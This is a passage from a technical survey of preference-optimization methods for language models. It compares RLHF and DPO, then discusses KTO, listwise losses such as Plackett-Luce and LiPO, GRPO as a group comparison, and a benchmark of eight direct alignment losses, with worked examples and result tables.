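The rest of this section compares two ways of using the same comparisons. The two-stage route fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it, while the direct route fits the policy with a loss such as DPO. Swamy and colleagues prove that both have the same solutions under these conditions:

- Both use the Bradley-Terry likelihood on the same data.
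- The reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can express implicitly.
- Both routes find the exact optimum.
- The policy can represent the solution, if the objective includes a reference policy.

The proof works because maximum likelihood does not depend on how you parameterize the model. Suppose the judge prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" 75% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is then log 3. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for that gap triples the reference policy's odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney". The DPO loss reaches its minimum when $\beta\rho = \log 3$, which also triples the odds.

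The theorem holds for any amount of data and any coverage. The apparent conflict with Song and colleagues' coverage theorem arises because that theorem limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so the two routes search different sets of rewards.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add another condition. They argue that the two routes are equivalent if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in every recorded pair:

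$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta} > 0$$

Equivalence does not need this condition. If the reference policy gives "Canberra" half the probability of "Sydney", the true reward for "Canberra" is higher by 1, and $\beta = 2$, the RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by $e^{0.5}$, from 0.50 to 0.82, so "Sydney" is still more likely. The judge prefers "Canberra" 73% of the time, and with enough comparisons DPO also stops at $\beta\rho = 1$ and odds of 0.82. The two policies are therefore the same even though the condition fails. This agrees with a more general result. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes reach the optimal policy whenever the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent the optimal policy.

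Yang and colleagues are right that a policy can improve on its reference, lower the DPO loss and still favour the rejected response. This may be common with long responses. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward gap of 1, the optimal policy favours the rejected response if the reference policy makes it more than about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. Ratios of that size are not unusual for responses of several hundred tokens. To address this problem, they add constraints to the RLHF objective that favour the chosen response.

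### When a model cannot express the truth

Real reward models and policies have limited capacity. Shi and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and work out what happens when one or both cannot represent the right answer. They measure success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
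| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can win, and they tie if both can express the same rewards |

A small example shows why a weak policy hurts DPO. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 6, −2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3, and $\beta$ is 1. The policy being trained cannot distinguish A from B, so it must give them equal probability.

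The two-stage route learns the true rewards and then finds the best policy available. The rewards of A and B average 2, so this policy answers A and B 46.8% of the time each and C 6.3% of the time. DPO has to fit two kinds of comparison with one margin. C almost never beats A but beats B 88% of the time, and DPO's best compromise is a policy whose implicit rewards predict that C wins 44% of the time. This policy answers A and B only 35.8% of the time each and C 28.3% of the time. The two-stage policy scores 1.66 on the true objective, and DPO scores 1.43. DPO averages win probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, so A's very large advantage over C has little effect on its fit.

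Suppose the policy can distinguish A from B but the reward model cannot. The reward model assigns both the same score, so training on those scores gives the policy no signal to prefer A. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy learns the difference.

Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO may fail to close the gap when only the policy is too weak, even with a sampling scheme meant to bring its objective closer to RLHF's. When both models are too weak and can express the same rewards, ordinary DPO and the two-stage method perform equally well, but online DPO can beat both because it fits comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

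They think that a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too weak in practice. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy has to choose each token according to what might follow. For each partial response, the optimal policy needs the value

$$q^*(\text{partial response}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid\text{partial response})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

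where the average runs over the ways the reference policy might finish it. A simple reward can lead to a complicated $q^*$, because the formula combines the reward with everything the reference policy might write. InstructGPT's developers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy.

With limited data, the two routes can differ in error even when both models are strong enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward learner that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to the order of $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants.

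The gap matters less in practice because the fast rate needs an estimator that searches over small sets of features, which is usually infeasible for large $d$. The efficient alternative has a guarantee of only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and the lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more. At those sample sizes, that guarantee is no better than DPO's error.

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage route did better than DPO with a perfect reward and a weak policy, but DPO did better with a weak reward model, whether the policy was strong or weak. These runs used online DPO, so they do not directly test the offline method.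 In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Tang and colleagues' experiments left open why online training helps when the judge has learned from the same labelled pairs as the offline policy.

Swamy and colleagues compared online and offline DPO using Pythia models on TL;DR summarization, with the same hyperparameters and starting model for both. The reward model was the same network with one added layer, trained on the same comparisons. For online training, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the chosen and rejected pair. Online DPO won by about 10–12 percentage points, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers reduced the amount of preference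 data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels.

They then looked for simpler explanations:

- **More training.** The gap remained when offline and online DPO took the same number of steps.
- **More examples.** Nearly tripling the amount of online data, by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, barely changed the win rate.
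- **More varied data for the reward model.** Online DPO still improved the offline policy when every training response came from the starting model.

Their explanation is that a rule for judging responses is often simpler than a rule for writing them. In a maze, for example, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, the reward model will find a good judging rule first. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies.

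Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the policy's size. The researchers also predicted that the online advantage would disappear if judging were no easier than writing, and tested this in two ways. First, they had the model write two-word summaries, which require very little planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point. Second, they used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. To judge this without seeing the human summary, a model would have to know its text, and could then simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO did, so the scores could still have risen.

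The coverage theory could also explain the smaller gap in the two-word test, because there are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones and a fixed dataset covers them better. The ROUGE-L test is harder to explain that way because its summaries were not restricted to two words. Learning a judge first may well help, but it doesn't explain Tang and colleagues' shuffling result, so it doesn't seem to be the only cause of the gap.

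### How well implicit rewards judge unfamiliar responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit rewards with explicit reward models. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three preference datasets, then measured how often each kind of reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one.

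Averaged over the nine combinations, implicit rewards were 76.7% accurate and explicit rewards 76.6% accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On five unfamiliar datasets, implicit rewards averaged 63.5% and explicit rewards 66.3%. The explicit model's average on these datasets was higher in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points.

The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, labelling the new pairs with either explicit or implicit rewards. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with explicit rewards and 11.1% with implicit ones, up from 10.1% after the initial DPO training.

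Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on how the new responses differ from the training data. They trained both kinds of reward from six models with one to eight billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
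| | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit rewards were much better when the wording changed but the subject did not. Implicit rewards were better when the subject changed and models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Xiao and colleagues' claim that implicit rewards perform poorly under distribution shift is therefore too broad. The studies also disagree about held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues found a gap of less than 3 points. The studies used different models and training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

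The clearest test used prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. There were only four chosen responses, which expressed agreement, and four rejected ones, which expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, explicit rewards still scored 100%, but implicit rewards scored about 2%, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

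Razin and colleagues explain this by working out how one training step changes the reward of a response that was not in the training pair. A language model represents a prompt and response internally as a vector $h$, and an explicit reward model multiplies that vector by learned weights. If only those weights change, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the reward of another response by

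$$\Delta r = \eta\,c\,\big\langle h_{\text{other}},\; h_{\text{chosen}}-h_{\text{rejected}}\big\rangle$$

where $c$ is a positive number that shrinks as the reward model ranks the pair more confidently. The reward rises if the response's vector is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. These vectors partly capture meaning, so a paraphrase of a chosen response usually gains too.

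Implicit rewards depend on the probabilities of specific tokens. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a response takes probability from other tokens that could appear there, including "absolutely". Raising the implicit reward of a response can therefore lower that of a paraphrase.

The simplest case is a one-token response with the model's internal vectors fixed. The normalizing term cancels when the DPO loss compares two tokens, so training changes only the output weights of tokens that appear in the data. Two tokens that never appeared keep the same relative probabilities, and their implicit rewards stay equal. The implicit reward can therefore do no better than chance at ranking them, whereas an explicit reward model may still rank them correctly. The paraphrase experiments show the same pattern with longer responses and internal vectors that change during training.

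This weakens part of the evidence for Swamy and colleagues' explanation. They also found that explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones, and took this as a sign that judging is easier to learn than writing. But an implicit reward can rank responses accurately without the policy learning to write correct ones. To rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$, the policy doesn't need to raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy could still write one only once in 45 million attempts.

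Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit ones because writing a good response is harder than recognizing one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start, which are easy to check but generally hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the policy did not generate a single valid route. The difficulty of writing therefore does not explain why implicit rewards are less accurate, though Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it may still explain why DPO policies perform worse than RLHF policies.

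### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured overoptimization in RLHF with gold and proxy models much like those Tang and colleagues later used. DPO has no separate proxy model. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO would overoptimize, though they wondered if a slight fall in one of their results was an example.

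Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization dataset with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and model size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. In most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs that moved far from the reference, the win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data.

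IPO usually stayed closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$, and it was less prone to overoptimization. DPO and SLiC behaved alike. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

A formula from the 2022 study fits the results fairly well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, then

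$$\text{quality} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, beyond which further movement lowers quality. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well. The results therefore support a rise and fall more strongly than they support this particular formula.

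Response length accounts for some of the overoptimization. The implicit reward tracked length more closely in the smallest model and in models that stayed close to the reference model. But a length penalty did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Developers would like a training statistic that warns them when quality has started to fall, but among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to win rate. The accuracy gaps between implicit and explicit rewards therefore do not directly predict which policy will write better responses.

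A falling probability of chosen responses is not a reliable warning either. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before preference optimization, so these responses resemble its own samples. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them is therefore approximately $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which starts at zero and must fall as the policy changes. In the experiments, win rate improved at first as this average fell, and declined only later.

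Overoptimization probably has a different cause in offline DPO than in RLHF. In RLHF, the policy finds new responses that the reward model scores too highly. Offline DPO never scores new responses during training, so the policy can't exploit such errors. Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the loss leaving too much undetermined, as it did with policies A and B in the Australian example. Judging new responses may help, but it does not fully prevent overoptimization, since Tang and colleagues' online policies overoptimized too.

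## Unpaired, pairwise and listwise: what the loss compares

The terms "pointwise", "pairwise" and "listwise" can describe a method's data or its loss, which may be of different types. The data may be single responses labelled good or bad, pairs with one response preferred, or ranked lists. The loss may score each response separately, compare two responses, or compare a whole list.

Developers often convert one format into another. They can split $n$ pairs into $2n$ single examples by labelling every winner good and every loser bad, or cut a ranking of four responses into six pairs. Converting single labels into pairs is harder because each pair requires a good and a bad response to the same prompt.

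These conversions make some methods hard to classify. Gao and colleagues list RRHF as listwise but note that its loss compares pairs. ReMax subtracts the reward of a second response from that of the first. Gao and colleagues discuss it under pointwise methods but say it should count as pairwise.

### KTO: a loss for single labels

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for responses labelled only as good or bad. Such labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

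For the rest of this section, let $r$ be the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of a response. The KTO loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v$, where

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the response is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good responses and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones, and both are 1 by default. The reference point $z_0$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. The loss falls when a good response's log-ratio rises above this average or a bad response's log-ratio falls below it.

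Because sampling new responses to measure $z_0$ would be slow, KTO estimates it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing a negative average with zero. The loss therefore compares a response's log-ratio with an estimate of the policy's average, rather than with the log-ratio of another response to the same prompt. The gradient calculation treats $z_0$ as a constant.

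The Australian example shows how KTO differs from DPO. Policies A and B have the same margin, but policy B gives "Canberra" less probability than the reference did. With $\beta = 1$, DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney" with a strength of 0.25 each under both policies. KTO's strengths are 0.235 and 0.229 under policy A, but 0.208 and 0.107 under policy B, so under policy B it raises the chosen response about twice as strongly as it lowers the rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$ this difference almost disappears, so KTO may give little protection against likelihood displacement at common settings.

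KTO also behaves differently when labels conflict. Suppose a fraction $p$ of judges label a response good and the rest label it bad. With $u = \beta(r-z_0)$ and both weights equal to 1, the expected loss is

$$p\,(1-\sigma(u)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(u) = p-(2p-1)\,\sigma(u)$$

If $p$ is above one half, this keeps falling as $u$ rises. With a 75% preference for "Canberra" and $\beta = 1$, DPO's gradient reaches zero once the odds of "Canberra" have tripled. KTO has no such stopping point while $z_0$ stays fixed, although its gradient shrinks as the sigmoid flattens.

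The sigmoid also flattens at the other end, so a good response with a very low log-ratio contributes almost nothing to KTO's gradient, whereas DPO's gradient is largest for badly misranked pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this helps when such examples are mislabelled but can lead to underfitting when they are merely difficult.

### How KTO compares with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with up to 30 billion parameters using DPO and KTO on the same preference pairs, which they split into single examples for KTO. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO performed about as well as DPO. Without fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better on Llama 7B and 30B, and the two did not differ significantly on Pythia. A simpler pointwise method, an offline version of PPO with rewards of +1 and −1, matched DPO on every model except Llama 30B.

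They also tested variations of KTO on Zephyr, a fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter model, using UltraFeedback:

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both responses from each pair | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a log-sigmoid curve, as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 |

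The last row is the most useful for judging this axis because it keeps the loss pointwise but replaces KTO's curve with DPO's. This change cuts KTO's lead on GSM8K from 13.5 points to 2.5 and puts it slightly behind on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Most of KTO's advantage here seems to come from the shape of the curve. Tuning may also have affected the comparison. The best learning rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, but the researchers used DPO's default for every method unless they stated otherwise.

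Two other experiments used data that was closer to unpaired. On Llama 7B, KTO still outperformed DPO with 90% of the good examples discarded and $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate. On Mistral 7B, keeping only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset removed 72% of the data, and KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals extend more than 3.5 points either way, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it outperforms DPO.

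The balance between good and bad labels can strongly affect results. In *From Baselines to Preferences*, Arcan (2026) trained models with DPO, ORPO and KTO to classify mental-health interviews and found that rebalancing the classes was decisive for some methods but not others.

### Losses for ranked lists

The Plackett-Luce model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from the whole list, remove it, then pick the best of the remainder. If the implicit rewards, in ranked order, are $s_1,\dots,s_K$ (each is $\beta$ times the log-ratio), the loss is

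$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a judge ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, and their implicit rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The probability of choosing A first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 66.5%, and the probability of then choosing B over C is 73.1%. The whole ranking has a probability of 48.6% and a loss of 0.721.

Splitting the ranking into three pairs and adding their DPO losses gives 0.313 + 0.127 + 0.313 = 0.753. The gradients are also similar. The Plackett-Luce loss raises A with a strength of 0.335, raises B with 0.024 and lowers C with 0.359. The summed DPO loss raises A and lowers C with a strength of 0.388 each, and its gradient on B is zero. With two responses, the two losses are identical.

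RRHF splits the ranking into pairs but uses a different loss. If $p_i$ is the average log-probability per token of response $i$, its ranking term adds $\max(0,\,p_j-p_i)$ for every pair in which $i$ ranks above $j$. For three responses, ranked from best to worst, with averages of −1.0, −0.8 and −1.5, only the first two are in the wrong order, so the term is 0.2. A second term trains the policy by imitation.

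Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, argue that losses based only on order waste information. A list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produces the same Plackett-Luce loss as one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second list is almost a tie. Their own loss, LiPO-λ, borrows a weighting from research on search engines. It adds up the DPO losses of all the pairs, multiplying each by

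$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\psi$ is a response's label and $\tau$ is its rank according to the policy's current implicit rewards. The first factor is large when two responses differ greatly in quality, and the second when one is near the top of the policy's ranking and the other is further down. With base-2 logarithms and the policy's ranking in the right order, the weight for the best and worst responses is 0.49 in the first list and 0.01 in the second.

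To compare losses, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned 770-million-parameter T5 model. An 11-billion-parameter model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average probability of winning. The table gives win rates against the dataset's own answers, as judged by PaLM 2-L.

| Loss | Form | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Pointwise | 39.9% | 22.0% |
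| Sigmoid cross-entropy | Pointwise | 49.3% | 25.7% |
| Hinge (SLiC) | Pairwise | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Logistic (DPO) | Pairwise | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Softmax | Listwise | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Plackett-Luce | Listwise | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | Listwise | 68.3% | 47.9% |

A listwise loss did not help by itself. Plackett-Luce was no better than DPO on the same lists, and softmax was much worse. LiPO-λ did better, but it is a weighted sum of pairwise losses, and the benefit came from the weights. Longer lists helped most losses, though only LiPO-λ improved steadily as the lists grew.

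Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, compared with 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce. On the helpfulness task, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on TL;DR and 1.0 on helpfulness, with intervals of about ±0.9 points. It also came first on lists that people had ranked, by 27.1% to 25.5%, but that test had only 155 prompts, so the lead amounts to two or three prompts.

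The pointwise results are weaker evidence than they look because every loss used $\beta = 0.05$. Squared error trains each implicit reward to equal its label, and the labels average 0.5. At this $\beta$, a reward of 0.5 requires a response to be about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which is impossible for a model's typical responses. Sigmoid cross-entropy avoids this problem because its average target is near zero. It still did poorly, though a different $\beta$ might have helped.

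### GRPO as a comparison within a group

GRPO gives every response its own score, but the score depends on the rest of the group. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the responses are correct, with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Put these into the advantage formula, ignore clipping and the KL penalty, and the gradient for the group becomes

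$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar g_{+}-\bar g_{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g_+$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct responses and $\bar g_-$ is the average over the incorrect ones. Subtracting one average from the other is the same as averaging the difference over every pair of a correct and an incorrect response. Each such difference is the direction of a DPO step, so, as *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows, GRPO and DPO differ here only in the positive weights they give to pairs.

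The factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ determines how much each prompt contributes. It is 0.5 when half the responses are correct, 0.24 when one of 16 is correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, use GRPO with a group size of two, the smallest that allows a comparison. If only one response is correct, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both advantages are zero and the pair gives no learning signal. They describe this as an online form of DPO, but it lacks DPO's adaptive weight, which shrinks as the margin grows, and it keeps GRPO's clipping and division by response length.

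Wu and colleagues argue that, over many updates, small groups achieve much the same thing as large ones, which are usually favoured because they estimate the average reward more accurately. If a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, a correct response in a group of two has an incorrect partner with probability $1-p$, so its expected advantage is $1-p$. In a very large group the advantage is $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At $p = 0.1$ the two advantages are 0.9 and 3.0, and at $p = 0.5$ they are 0.5 and 1.0. Groups of two therefore give relatively less weight to very hard and very easy prompts, but the direction of the update is the same on average.

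In their experiments, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. Performance is most likely to drop on hard prompts. When the policy succeeds 10% of the time, all the rewards are equal in 82% of pairs, compared with about 19% of groups of 16.

Other experiments give more reason to use large groups. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), seven-billion-parameter models learned most from a given number of prompts with groups of 32, the largest size tested. When computation was fixed instead, small groups were better at low budgets and large groups at high budgets. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports larger fluctuations with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. These results fit the view that group size mainly affects noise,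 though noise still hurts training.

The phrase "secretly DPO" in the paper's subtitle is stronger than the mathematics supports. Wu and colleagues call a loss contrastive if its gradient raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, whatever the coefficients, so KTO is contrastive too. The narrower property that GRPO and DPO share, and KTO lacks, is that their upward and downward pushes on the responses to a prompt cancel exactly.

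### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether this difference matters. They compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four that they classify as pointwise:

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| ASFT | $-\log\sigma(\beta o_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$ |
| NCA | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$ |
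| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\big(r_w-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(r_l+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. ASFT, like ORPO, instead uses the log-odds $o = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the policy's length-normalized probability of the response. At $\beta = 1$, ASFT is ordinary binary classification, with a loss of $-\log\pi_w-\log(1-\pi_l)$.

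ORPO and ASFT were designed to combine imitation and preference training in one stage, without a $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved imitation into a separate fine-tuning stage that all eight methods shared, and added a $\beta$ to both losses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, and ASFT's from 14.5% to 16.4%. Tuning $\beta$ then raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43.4 points over the default setting, bringing it close to the other methods.

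For chat, the researchers trained the models first on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then on UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss and, in most cases, several learning rates. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models and tests with checkable answers. The table shows each method's best result, which for mathematics is an average over six benchmarks.

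| Loss | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairwise** | | | | | | |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| **Pointwise** | | | | | | |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
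| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. Arena-Hard scores were 19.0 to 21.5 for pairwise losses and 13.5 to 17.3 for pointwise ones. The same split appeared on Mistral 7B, but some of the gaps were small. On AlpacaEval, for example, SimPO (pairwise) scored 23.1% and Cal-DPO (pointwise) scored 22.5%.

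There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The actual division produced the largest difference of the 70 on all four chat measures at eight billion parameters. A permutation test therefore gives $p = 1/70 = 0.014$ for each measure, the smallest value the test allows. The four results are not independent, because they come from the same eight models.

Results at three billion parameters were mixed. The $p$-value was again 0.014 on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval without length control, but 0.057 with length control and 0.443 on MT-Bench. On summarization, seven of the eight methods scored between 90.2% and 92.6%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, scored highest.

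The 8B result does not depend on a single configuration, since every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise one on AlpacaEval when the researchers averaged each method's three best configurations. The pairwise losses also tended to do better at a given KL divergence, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The ordering was less clear with little fine-tuning, as ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO after training on only 3% of UltraChat.

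### Losses that differ in one respect

Most of the eight losses differ in several ways, but ORPO and ASFT, in the versions tested here, differ only in what they compare. ORPO applies a log-sigmoid function to the difference between two responses' log-odds, while ASFT applies it to each response's log-odds separately. ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on both chat benchmarks with an eight-billion-parameter model, but only marginally higher on AlpacaEval with a three-billion-parameter model.

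Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated this comparison on mathematics with two other ways of scoring a response, one from AlphaPO and the other from a version of DPO based on forward KL divergence.

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.66 | 29.03 | 32.77 | 30.78 |
| AlphaPO | 29.45 | 29.22 | 31.58 | 29.23 |
| Forward KL | 26.73 | 26.43 | 28.39 | 27.50 |

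The pairwise version won all six comparisons, by less than one point at 7 billion parameters and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14 billion. This is some of the best evidence for any axis so far, because the versions differed in one part of the loss and each was tuned separately.

Using log-odds instead of log-ratios had no consistent effect in these experiments. The closest test is between DPO and ORPO, since both are pairwise and use a logistic curve in this protocol. DPO was ahead at three billion parameters on AlpacaEval, ORPO was ahead at eight billion, and they tied on mathematics at 14 billion. Only two of the eight losses use log-odds, so there could still be small effects.

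### Why comparing might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the gap by how each kind of loss treats the average score of the responses to a prompt. Suppose $r_w = 2$, $r_l = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. The gradients with respect to the two scores are:

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, pairwise | −0.269 | +0.269 | 0 |
| $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$, pointwise | −0.119 | +0.731 | +0.612 |

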